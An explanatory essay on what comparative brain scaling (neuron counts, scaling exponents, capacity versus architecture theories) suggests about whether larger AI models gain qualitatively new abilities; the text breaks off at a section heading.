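# What comparative brain scaling reveals about whether bigger AI models gain new kinds of behaviour

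## How the size of brains and AI models is measured, and what counts as a new kind of behaviour

Comparative brain scaling is the study of how the number of nerve cells, their connections and the animals' abilities change as brains get larger from one species to the next. According to Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), brain mass varies by a factor of about 100,000 among mammals alone. AI models also vary widely in size, and developers have improved them largely by making them bigger. Adding more of the same parts usually improves performance. It is much less clear whether it also produces kinds of behaviour that smaller systems lack altogether, and people in both fields argue about this.

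Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities, and they would like to predict what the next, larger model will be able to do before anyone builds it. Tests on successive models give a usable forecast if abilities improve gradually. But if abilities appear without warning, today's model failing to break into a computer network is weak evidence that its successor will fail too. Animal brains are the only other large collection of learning systems that exist at many sizes, so people look to them for hints. Any comparison depends on measuring size properly, and brain size turned out to be harder to measure than it looks.

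### Neurons, synapses and the parts of a brain

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when the input is strong enough, sends its own signal down a long fibre called an axon. Signals pass from one neuron to another at junctions called synapses, and much of learning consists of changes in the strength of these synapses. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives about 92,000 neurons and nearly a billion synapses per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, or roughly 10,000 synapses for each neuron. Brains also contain many other cells, mostly glia, which support the neurons.

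The cerebral cortex is the layered sheet of tissue that covers the mammalian brain and handles much of perception, planning and memory. Birds don't have one, so biologists compare them with mammals using a broader region, the pallium, which is the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals the pallium includes the cortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, while in birds it consists mostly of clusters of cells. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) treats the bird and mammalian pallium as the same structure, inherited from a common ancestor, so the number of neurons in a crow's pallium can be compared with the number in a monkey's.

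The choice of brain region can reverse a ranking of species by neuron count. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number, with 97.5 percent of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, that the elephant's cortex has twice the mass of the human cortex but only a third of its neurons. Her group had predicted that the whole elephant brain would have fewer neurons than the human brain. When that prediction failed, she concluded that the limit on cognition lies in the cortex. This may well be right, but she drew the conclusion after seeing the count.

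### Counting cells by dissolving the tissue

For most of the twentieth century, nobody had counted the neurons in a whole human brain, though textbooks gave the number as 100 billion. When Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 where that number came from, none could cite an original source. Researchers mostly compared species by brain mass, assuming that a heavier brain has proportionately more neurons, whatever the species.

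Herculano-Houzel and Lent published a way round this in 2005, the isotropic fractionator. It turns brain tissue into a soup. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe the steps as they applied them to one hemisphere of a whale's brain:

1. They cut the preserved tissue into small blocks, 148 of them for the cortex alone, and weighed each one.
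2. They ground each block in detergent. This breaks up the cells and leaves the nuclei floating free. Every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells.
3. They stained the DNA in the nuclei, shook the liquid until it was uniform, and counted the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope. Multiplying by the total volume gave the number of cells in the block.
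4. They added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei to see what fraction carried it. That fraction of the cell count is the neuron count.

The main alternative is stereology, in which researchers stain thin slices of tissue, count the cells in a sample of small patches and extrapolate to the whole. It keeps the position of every cell, but it is slow, and because neurons are packed much more densely in some places than in others, a badly chosen sample gives a wrong total. The soup avoids this sampling problem because it has no dense or sparse places, but it loses the anatomy. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* notes that homogenizing tissue destroys information about the layers of the cortex. The antibody also misses some neurons, since some types lack NeuN.

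The counting methods agree where researchers have compared them on a small region. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports matching estimates from dissolved and sliced tissue in the visual cortex of a single chimpanzee. On very large brains, the methods give very different results. Earlier researchers, using slices, estimated that the minke whale's cortex had 12.8 billion neurons, while Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues estimated 3.2 billion. They blame undersampling in the earlier work, which is plausible for a cortex of two kilograms. They also had a stake in the result, as they acknowledge, because the higher whale counts would undermine the idea that cortical neuron number tracks cognitive ability. They obtained their own figure by doubling the count from half of one animal's brain.

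For humans the method gives about 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, along with about 85 billion other cells. These estimates are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the 86 billion is an average over four men's brains, and that such a small sample only narrows the average for men to between 73 and 99 billion. The one other whole-brain study he could find, on five elderly women, used the same technique and gave 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. An error of a quarter hardly matters when comparing a human with a mouse, which has around 75 million neurons, but it would matter for any argument that depends on small differences between large brains.

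### Why equal brains can hold unequal numbers of neurons

A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams, an example that Herculano-Houzel uses in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) to show that brain mass is a poor guide to behaviour. Two such brains might differ because they have different numbers of neurons. The capybara, a giant South American rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, while the capuchin monkey has a 52-gram brain with 3.7 billion neurons and about four times as many in its cortex.

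The reason is that rodent neurons get bigger as they get more numerous. Among rodents, larger brains have larger neurons (counting all the branches by which they connect), so the tissue becomes sparser as the brain grows. In primates the average neuron stays about the same size. Herculano-Houzel expresses both patterns as power laws, in which brain mass *M* rises with neuron count *N* raised to some exponent:

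- rodents: *M* ∝ *N*^1.550
- primates: *M* ∝ *N*^1.056

An exponent of 1 would mean that brain mass and neuron count grow in proportion. With these values, a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much, while a primate brain with ten times as many weighs only about 11 times as much.

The same rule gives the weight of a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number. That is about 54 times the capybara's 1.6 billion, and 54^1.55 is about 480, so the brain would weigh 480 times the capybara's 75 grams, or 36 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel, using the line fitted to all her rodents, gets 35 kilograms, while the heaviest known brains weigh about 9 kilograms.

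That figure is a long extrapolation, and the exponent has since changed. Using counts from many more species, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give 1.291 for non-primate mammals as a group, including rodents, and 1.130 for primates. On the newer line, a non-primate brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh between 6 and 8 kilograms, depending on which of their published figures one starts from. That is about the size of a sperm whale's brain, so the old claim that such a brain is probably impossible no longer holds for the whole brain. It still holds for the cortex, where the newer exponents are far apart, at 1.576 for non-primates and 1.087 for primates. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, five times as many as the minke whale's. Scaling up the whale's 2.05-kilogram cortex to that number multiplies its weight by about 12.6 (5 to the power 1.576), which gives 26 kilograms, compared with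 1.2 kilograms for the human cortex.

Humans, then, have a great many neurons in a brain of manageable size because they are primates. Herculano-Houzel goes further and argues that the human brain is simply a scaled-up primate brain, with about the number of cells one would predict for a primate brain of its mass and nothing exceptional in its composition. Her 2009 predictions for a 1.5-kilogram brain, beside the human counts, look like this:

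| | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human, counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons in cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The total number of neurons in the human brain fits the primate rule very well. The cortex fits less well. She describes it as slightly below expectation, but its 16 billion neurons are more than a third short of the 25 billion the rule predicts. This counts against the claim that the human cortex is specially enlarged. The cortex accounts for 82 percent of the brain's mass but only 19 percent of its neurons, and that share of neurons is ordinary among mammals.

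The claim concerns numbers of cells in large divisions of the brain. It leaves room for human-specific changes in wiring or in the proportions of smaller areas, as Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser. It also doesn't establish that neuron count determines what an animal can do. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls the evidence for that ambiguous, even for primates. Herculano-Houzel estimates that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. She suggests that because neurons work in combination, the increase from gorillas to humans might add far more ability than the increase from baboons to gorillas, perhaps with thresholds along the way. That would be a biological counterpart to abilities appearing suddenly in AI models, but it is speculation, and she had no measurements of ability to compare with the counts.

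Changes in the scaling rule seem to be rare. Kverková and colleagues assembled neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals and found only four major shifts in over 300 million years: with the first birds, with the first mammals, in the bird group that includes parrots, songbirds and owls, and in the primates. Otherwise, lineages mostly kept the rule they had inherited. Animals that follow different rules can have very different numbers of neurons for their size. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has about 83 million neurons, half as many as a goldcrest, a songbird that weighs less than five grams.

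### Correcting for the size of the body

Before cell counts were available, the most popular measure that ranked humans first was the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. The expected value comes from a curve fitted across many species, usually with brain mass rising as body mass to the power of about 3/4. A quotient of 1 means an average brain for the body. Humans score about 7, a figure that *Scaling the human niche* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats.

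The quotient depends on the curve used to predict brain size from body size. The human brain is seven times as large as predicted from mammals in general, about three times as large as predicted from monkeys and apes, and only 10 percent off the prediction from the mixed sample of primates in Herculano-Houzel's laboratory. The usual method draws a straight line on logarithmic axes, but *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) found in 1,504 mammals that the line bends, with brain mass rising more slowly as bodies get larger. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) extended the result to 4,679 species, from insects to whales. It gives the example of the sperm whale, whose brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms. The straight line predicts 12 kilograms, which gives the whale a quotient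 of 0.65 and makes its brain look much too small for its body. The bent line predicts about 7 kilograms, which raises the quotient to 1.1. Some of what earlier researchers read as differences in intelligence between large and small animals may therefore have come from fitting the wrong curve.

### Parameters, training compute and loss

An AI model's developers choose its size, so nobody has to measure it. A language model is a network of simple units that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, mostly the strengths of the connections between units. In training, the model processes a very large body of text, called the training data, and after each batch every parameter is adjusted slightly so that the model would have given a higher probability to the tokens that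 actually came next. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For standard models, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron, so a model's parameter count and an animal's neuron count measure different things.

Loss is the average error of the model's predictions. If the model gave the correct next token a probability *p*, the error on that token is −ln *p*: zero for complete confidence in the right answer, and larger the more the text surprised it. Loss falls in a very regular way as models grow. The standard scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), is

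*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

where

- *L* is the loss;
- *N* is the number of parameters (in the brain formulas above the same letter stood for neurons);
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training data;
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable;
- *A* and *B* are constants that set how much a shortage of parameters or of data costs;
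- *a* and *b* are exponents that set how quickly those costs shrink.

Hoffmann's team estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406.4, *B* at 410.7, *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.084 and 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Making the model ten times larger with the same data lowers the middle term to 0.038 and the loss to 1.89, an improvement of about 2 percent. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the data and got noticeably different constants, much as the rodent exponent changed when more animals were added, but the same form of equation still fit.

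The formula predicts only loss, not abilities such as arithmetic, chess or writing malicious software. It can't be used to work out what a model with a loss of 1.89 can do that one with a loss of 1.94 cannot. It also covers only training on text, while developers now put their models through further stages that reward good answers. The rules for rodents and primates are more limited still, because they only relate one measure of size to another. Biologists have no accepted equivalent of *L* for animals, a single measure of performance that falls smoothly from mouse to human.

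In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Researchers still dispute how many of the reported cases come from the models and how many from the way the tests are scored. Because the definition depends partly on what an observer could have predicted, a better forecasting method could mean that an ability no longer counts as emergent, even if the models stay the same.

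### Three meanings of "new kind of behaviour"

The claim that size brings new behaviour can mean at least three different things, each of which needs different evidence. People who disagree about the claim often have different meanings in mind.

A score jump is a steep rise in a test score, from near chance to well above it, over a small range of scale. When OpenAI tested its GPT-3 models on adding three-digit numbers in 2020, the version with 13 billion parameters was right less than 10 percent of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right about 80 percent of the time. The mirror test provides an example in animals. An experimenter secretly marks an animal's face and watches whether it uses a mirror to find the mark. In Gordon Gallup's original experiments of 1970, chimpanzees used the mirror this way, but macaques, whose brains are about a fifth of the size, did not. In 2017 Liangtang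 Chang and colleagues reported that macaques could pass after a few weeks of training, so the jump was real but did not show a limit on what the smaller brain could learn.

A change of mechanism means that a larger system solves a task by a different internal method from a smaller one. The psychologist Duane Rumbaugh taught primates of many species to choose one of two objects for food, then swapped which object earned the food. The better small-brained primates such as lemurs had learned the first arrangement, the worse they did after the swap, as one would expect of a habit. For great apes, better learning made the swap easier, which suggests that they had learned something more like a rule. Language models show a comparable difference. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models a few example reviews with the labels reversed,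 so that praise counted as "negative". Small models kept labelling by the ordinary meaning of the words, while the largest tended to follow the reversed examples. Both methods give the same answers when the labels are normal, so a test score alone would not have revealed the difference. In both cases the researchers inferred the method from behaviour, which is weaker evidence than examining the brain or model directly.

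The most demanding claim is a change of reach, where a larger system can learn a class of problems that a smaller one cannot learn at all. The textbook AI example is the rule "one or the other, but not both". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in the 1960s that a network whose inputs connect directly to a single output unit cannot learn this rule however long it trains, but a network with a middle layer of two units can. Honeybees can learn the same rule with smells, where either of two odours alone means sugar and the mixture means none. In 2015, Jean-Marc Devaud and colleagues anaesthetised bees' mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the insect brain, and found that the bees lost this ability but could still learn simpler distinctions between odours.

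We can prove that the artificial network is unable to do the task, but the evidence that an animal is unable to do one is usually just a record of failures, and the animal may have failed because the experimenter taught it badly. Neither example can separate the effect of extra units or neurons from the effect of a different circuit, a problem that recurs throughout the dispute. The middle layer adds units to the network but also changes the path that information takes from input to output, and the mushroom bodies give a bee both extra neurons and a particular circuit.

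## The view that more capacity alone produces new abilities

Some researchers think that extra capacity is enough to produce new kinds of behaviour, without any new circuit. The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi make the fullest case for this in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in information capacity, meaning how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts (memory, attention, learning and so on) in a given time. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon agrees with Darwin that humans and other primates differ only in degree, but adds that "those differences in degree lead to differences in the kind". She and Piantadosi also hold that other species could never learn human-like rules with the capacity they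 have.

Many rival theories propose that a single special adaptation, which Cantlon and Piantadosi call a silver bullet, set humans apart. One candidate is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Another is recursion, which lets a speaker put one sentence inside another, as in "Mary thinks that it is raining". Joseph Henrich credits shared culture instead (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, Harvard Magazine, 2023). Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that the silver bullets can't all be the one key ingredient, and that an adaptation for grammar would do little for toolmaking. Humans also outperform other primates on tasks that none of the proposed adaptations explains, such as remembering pictures.

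The number of neurons in the cortex depends on how many progenitor cells an embryo has and how long they keep producing neurons, so a small genetic change that prolongs this production could enlarge most of the cortex at once. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe the result as greater neural density. That doesn't fit the cell counts well, because the human cortex has fewer neurons than the primate rule predicts for a brain of its mass. The theory works better as a claim about the number of neurons.

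### Partial success by other species

If humans differ from other species only in having more general capacity, other species should manage short or simple versions of tasks thought to be unique to humans and fail as the tasks get longer. In one imitation experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one- or two-stage solutions to a puzzle box, but only children aged three or four copied three-stage solutions. Chimpanzees can use around 20 different tools, yet animals rarely use one tool to make another.

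The most detailed comparison concerns language. Researchers trained a bonobo and a human child from the age of three months to use a keyboard of symbols and to follow spoken English. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood more than it produced. It could tell "put some water in the coke" from the reverse, so it was using word order, but it had trouble with requests like "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this trouble to memory. A defender of recursion could reply that "the peas and the sweet potatoes" is a phrase built from two smaller phrases, and that recursion is the ability to build such phrases.

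Cantlon and Piantadosi had tested recursion more directly in 2020, in an experiment with Stephen Ferrigno and others. They taught people and macaques sequences of symbols, then offered new combinations that a learner could arrange either by nesting one pair inside another or by simple order. American adults, American children and Amazonian villagers all tended to nest. Macaques did so only after additional training. Children with better working memory (the short-term store for the task at hand) nested more. Crows later did at least as well as the macaques on the same task, despite having much smaller brains.

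These results count against the strict claim that other animals lack such abilities. They are weaker evidence for the capacity theory, because most rival theories would also predict partial success. An adaptation for grammar or theory of mind must have evolved from something, and its forerunners would probably appear in apes.

### Gaps in basic learning and memory

A general capacity should also make a difference on tasks that have nothing to do with language or social life. In oddity learning, an animal sees three wooden objects, two alike and one different, and finds food under the odd one. Guessing gives 33 percent. Strong and Hedges (1966), in *Comparative studies in simple oddity learning*, compared cats, raccoons, monkeys and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees and monkeys reached 60 percent within 1,152 trials, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Reaching 90 percent took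 the chimpanzees 2,208 trials and the monkeys 3,508. In a related experiment, children aged three to five needed an average of 203 trials, and six-year-olds needed 96. (Cantlon and Piantadosi describe 203 as a fifth of the chimpanzees' figure, but it is about an eleventh.)

They collect similar gaps from many other experiments. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in a single session of five hours. Pigeons needed 700 sessions to learn 1,000 pictures, and baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000. Some of the other comparisons are easier to put side by side:

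| Task | Humans | Other primates | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oddity learning, trials to 90 percent correct | 203 (ages 3 to 5) | 2,208 (chimpanzees) | 11 times |
| Telling sequences apart, trials to 90 percent correct | 30 | 400 (macaques) | 13 times |
| Repeating a series of locations, longest series above chance | 6 items | 4 items (baboons) | 1.5 times |
| Recognising items from a list, relative speed of forgetting | 1 | 3 (monkeys) | 3 times |

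Humans do better on every measure, as the theory requires, but their advantage ranges from 1.5 to 13 times. Elsewhere Cantlon and Piantadosi write that evolution doubled human capacity, and they cite an estimate that people have 50 times the memory of baboons. Trials and items are different units, so these numbers needn't agree. But if one general quantity underlies them all, it would help to know how it produces each one.

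Trial counts also depend heavily on the procedure. Thomas and Frost (1983) describe results from a harder kind of oddity problem, in which the objects also differ in irrelevant ways. Apes needed 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060. The apes were still faster than the monkeys, but they needed less than a third as many trials as the chimpanzees had taken on the easier problem. Larger brains also don't do better on every basic measure. Granger (2020), in *Toward the quantification of cognition*, cites a review that found no obvious link between relative brain size and how long animals hold things in working memory, with primates doing no better than rats.

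The evidence on sequences is the most contested. Much of it comes from Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, who gathered 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. Animals regularly confused a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, or even with green followed by green, sometimes after thousands of trials. Ghirlanda and colleagues think that animals don't store the order of events faithfully at all. Each light leaves a fading trace in memory, and the animal responds to whatever mixture of traces is present at the end. On this account humans have a different way of encoding sequences, which is much closer to a silver bullet than to a general increase in capacity. (Storing order has a price, and *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) reviews work on such costs. Ten stimuli make 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered triples,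 and an animal that treats each as distinct has far more to learn.)

The capacity theory depends on animals storing sequences in roughly the human way and then running out of room, and later experiments haven't settled whether they do. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023), bonobos did not remember sequences with any precision, while five people averaged 79 percent correct after about 22 trials. Reindl and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* that chimpanzees and humans both told sequences apart more easily when the order made causal sense. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that the findings fit their own account.

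### Why a pattern can need four items

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a small difference in memory can determine whether a learner finds a pattern at all. Their example is the sequence ABAB. Suppose a learner sees one letter at a time and can remember only the last few.

1. With room for two letters, it holds AB. Nothing has recurred, so there is no pattern to find.
2. With room for three, it holds ABA. A has come back, but this might be the start of ABAC or ABAA, or a complete mirror pattern.
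3. With room for four, it holds ABAB. The pair AB has now occurred twice in a row, and "repeat AB" describes everything in memory.

A learner with room for three letters never reaches the last step, because the fourth letter pushes out the first and leaves BAB. Haun (2025) uses the same example in the encyclopedia entry *Uniquely Human Cognition* to show how a difference in quantity can become a difference in quality.

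The example holds for a learner with no other memory, but real animals have other memory. Each time B follows A, an animal can strengthen its association between the two. After enough exposure it will expect B after A and A after B while holding only one letter in mind, so it will predict ABABAB perfectly. It will lack the abstract rule that would let it recognise the same pattern in CDCD. Holding three items in mind may be enough even for that, because the rule "each item matches the one before last" covers both sequences and a learner can check it three items at a time.

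*Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* (2026) describes an experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues in which seven-month-old infants heard three-syllable patterns, such as XYX, and seemed to recognise them in new syllables. The budgerigars, as the title indicates, did less well on a visual version. So four items can't be the minimum for abstract rules in general, though some animals struggle with patterns of three.

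Cantlon and Piantadosi also ran a simulation, which makes the argument less dependent on one example. Their learner searches for the shortest program that would generate the sequence it has seen, using built-in operations such as pairing two things or repeating a thing. For abbabbabb, one such program is

repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3)

This program pairs b with b, puts a in front, and repeats the result three times. Counting each operation, letter and number as one piece, the program has seven pieces, so it is shorter than the nine-letter sequence. The program for abbabb has a 2 instead of a 3 but still has seven pieces, while the sequence has only six letters, so the learner would do better to memorise the sequence.

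One study compared every possible sequence, at each length, with the shortest program that generates it. For short sequences, there was generally no program shorter than the sequence itself. Shorter programs appeared only once the learner's memory passed four or five items. Below that point, even an ideal learner can only memorise the sequence and cannot extend it.

The threshold depends on which operations the learner starts with. A ready-made operation for doubling things would make rules worthwhile sooner, and a learner without "repeat" would find fewer rules. The rival theories are about which operations humans have and other animals lack, so the simulation can't be used to choose between those theories and this one. It does show that two learners with identical operations can differ in kind because one can hold one or two more items.

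Humans and other primates are less clearly on opposite sides of this line. Baboons can repeat four locations. Chimpanzees that had practised for a year, over about 10,000 trials, generally performed within the human range at recalling the positions of five numerals flashed on a screen. If room for four or five items were enough for human-like rules, these animals should have such rules. By a common estimate, human adults also hold only about four separate items. They remember more by chunking, which means treating a familiar group, such as a word, as a single item. Perhaps the important difference between humans and other primates is how much each item can contain.

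### The log log *n* theorem

Cantlon and Piantadosi also draw on a theorem about Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can write on a memory tape as long as they need. The theorem concerns regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine can recognise with a fixed number of memory states, however long the strings get. The strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on form a regular language, because the machine only has to store the last letter. The strings AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on don't form one, because the machine must count the As to check that the Bs match, and there could be any number of them. Clauses nested inside other clauses pose the same problem in human language.

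In 1965 Stearns, Hartmanis and Lewis proved that a machine recognises only regular languages if its memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. This function grows very slowly. In base 2, it equals 4 for an input of 65,536 symbols and 5 for an input of 4.3 billion. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that a small increase in memory can produce a qualitatively different computer.

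The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support this use. It compares how memory grows as inputs get longer, whereas a mouse, a chimpanzee and a human each have a fixed amount of memory, and therefore a fixed number of states. Log log *n* grows slowly but eventually exceeds any fixed number, so all three can recognise only regular languages on inputs of unlimited length, and doubling their memory wouldn't change that.

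When inputs are limited in length, there is no such boundary. Rodriguez and Granger (2016) point out in *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity* that a large enough machine with a fixed number of states can perfectly imitate a more powerful grammar up to a fixed depth. Extra memory increases that depth. A counter with three bits can count up to 7 As, and one with four bits can count up to 15. Each further bit roughly doubles the limit, so the gain is fast but steady. People also have a depth limit, and most struggle with "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

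Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite the space hierarchy theorem, which shows that machines whose memory grows faster with the size of the problem can solve more problems. Giving a Turing machine a second tape, by contrast, does not let it compute anything new. Capacity matters more than layout here, but this theorem too is about growing memory. The theorems would apply better to a person with a notebook, since paper provides memory that can grow with the problem. Rodriguez and Granger consider people with pencil and paper a far more powerful system than people without, but the extra power comes from writing and not from a larger brain.

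### Larger brains built to the same plan

Antonio Rodriguez and Richard Granger reach a similar view from anatomy. Like Herculano-Houzel, they regard the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. They emphasise that the size of a mammal's brain predicts the size of almost any part of it. As brains get larger, the cortex, especially its front, grows faster than the other parts. By Granger's figures, the average region of the human brain is about three times as large as an ape's, but regions at the front are about eight times as large. Area 10, at the very front, takes up 0.74 percent of a bonobo's brain and 1.2 percent of a human's, as the overall trend predicts. If evolution enlarged the whole brain and added no special organ, the new abilities presumably came from the enlargement.

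The trend for area 10 comes from only six species of ape, including humans, so it can't rule out a modest enlargement specific to humans. It also covers only size, so a region of the predicted size could still have unusual wiring. Rodriguez and Granger accept that someone may yet discover a uniquely human cell type or circuit that explains language, but they want to see how much they can explain without assuming one.

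Proponents of this view need a mechanism by which more of the same tissue does something new. In their simulations, loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex, sorted inputs into categories and chained them into sequences. When one region passes its output to the next, the result is sequences of categories of sequences, and so on. This nested structure is formally the same as a grammar. For example, a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and many different sequences of words can fill each place.

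The system's memory determines how powerful a grammar it can handle. With no memory beyond its current state, it can manage only regular languages. A stack, which is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, is enough for AABB, because the machine can store each A and then remove one for every B. Stacks nested inside other stacks are enough for every human language that linguists have analysed in this way. Rodriguez and Granger suggest that the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories, works like a stack, because it replays recent sequences of places forwards and backwards. As brains get larger, the cortex grows faster than the hippocampus, and they conjecture that this lets larger brains nest more stacks. Language would then require a brain above a certain size. Past that size, they expect each further addition to the brain to bring less new computing power.

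This proposal is much more specific than "bigger is better", but most of it is conjecture. A stack returns items in reverse order, so forward replay isn't very good evidence for one, and Rodriguez and Granger don't demonstrate that a higher ratio of cortex to hippocampus produces nested stacks. Elephants and whales are also a problem for a size threshold for language, because their brains can weigh several times as much as a human's. Rodriguez and Granger mention evidence that whale song may need a stack, but leave the question open. Nested stacks are also a different memory system from a single stack, so if growth produces them, it has changed the architecture as well as the capacity.

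### What the theory implies for neural networks

Cantlon and Piantadosi see AI as support for their view, with some caution. They note that some models perform above the floor on certain tasks only once they have billions of parameters, that performance on other tasks improves smoothly, and that researchers dispute how much capacity matters. They also point out that experts in speech recognition, chess and computer vision spent years building in specialised knowledge, their version of a silver bullet, before simpler systems with more computing power overtook theirs. They add that large networks can memorise huge amounts of data, even when the labels are random, and that this ability is probably essential for finding deeper regularities.

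Granger also thinks that brains gain abilities by growing, but he was much less impressed by neural networks. In 2020 he said that DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and its successors memorised millions of examples. He also cited a Google system that had processed the Harry Potter books but couldn't answer how Harry met Hermione. Language models, which came out of the statistical approach he was criticising, now routinely answer such questions, so Cantlon and Piantadosi's view of neural networks is more convincing than his.

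Their four-item threshold doesn't carry over to these models, however. A language model's closest equivalent to holding items in mind is its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. OpenAI gave every GPT-3 model the same window of 2,048 tokens, so a lack of room for the digits doesn't explain why the smaller version usually got three-digit sums wrong. A parameter count is more like the capacity of long-term memory, and Cantlon and Piantadosi offer no threshold for that.

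### Measuring capacity separately from performance

The theory risks being circular. If the only sign that an animal has less capacity is that it does worse on tests, then capacity can't explain why it does worse. In *Evolution of Intelligence*, Thomas (1980) made the related complaint that numerical comparisons between species inevitably mix up intelligence with other abilities. A rat might fail a visual test because it sees poorly, or because it isn't hungry enough to try.

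An apparent limit can also come from how the animal is tested. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) describes pigeons that had learned a list of four items in order. In the standard test, which presents pairs from the list, pigeons have trouble with the middle pair. When experimenters mixed trials of that pair with trials of the full list, all four pigeons did well on it after only 16 exposures.

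Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly, and they suggest several methods. One is to time choices among increasing numbers of options. Reaction time rises with the information in the choice, which gives a rate in bits per second. Another is to measure how fast an animal learns separately from the error rate at which it levels off, since an animal that knows the rule but has lost interest will keep making mistakes. A third is to have the animal predict the next item in a patterned sequence and calculate from its accuracy how much of the pattern it has learned. This measure is closely related to a language model's loss, so in principle it could place animals and models on the same scale for a given sequence. Chunking is a problem for all these methods, because a person who turns a series of lights into a familiar phrase will seem to have more raw capacity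 than they do.

The best way to avoid this circularity is to measure capacity on one task and use it to predict success on a quite different one. Some studies of children have done this. In a false-belief task, a child has to say where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Most children succeed by about five. Researchers used tasks with no social content to measure how many relations children could handle at once, and this accounted for 80 percent of the age-related variation in false-belief success between the ages of three and five. The correlation could easily have been weak, so its strength is some evidence that capacity matters. It doesn't prove that capacity was the cause, because many other things improve at that age.

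Cantlon and Piantadosi list the equivalent test across species as future work. Researchers would measure how many items baboons, crows and chimpanzees can hold in mind, work out which patterns each species should be able to learn, and then try to teach them those patterns. If animals that could hold five items still failed to learn four-item rules after good training, capacity alone would not explain the results.

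## The view that new abilities come from changes in architecture

Some researchers trace new abilities to changes in how information moves through the brain. An animal with plenty of memory could still fail to learn a pattern if its brain never brought the relevant signals together. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) accept that most cognitive evolution was gradual, but argue that on a few occasions a change in the brain's layout allowed later animals to evolve abilities that had been out of reach.

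Barron and colleagues describe the change as one in computational architecture. A nervous system's computational architecture consists of its basic operations, representations and memory, together with its control flow, which is the order in which information passes from one operation to the next. They follow Granger in holding that simple and powerful computers differ mainly in how their memory lets them control this flow. Granger thinks brains get better memory by growing, but Barron and colleagues think the wiring has to change.

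### Five types of nervous system

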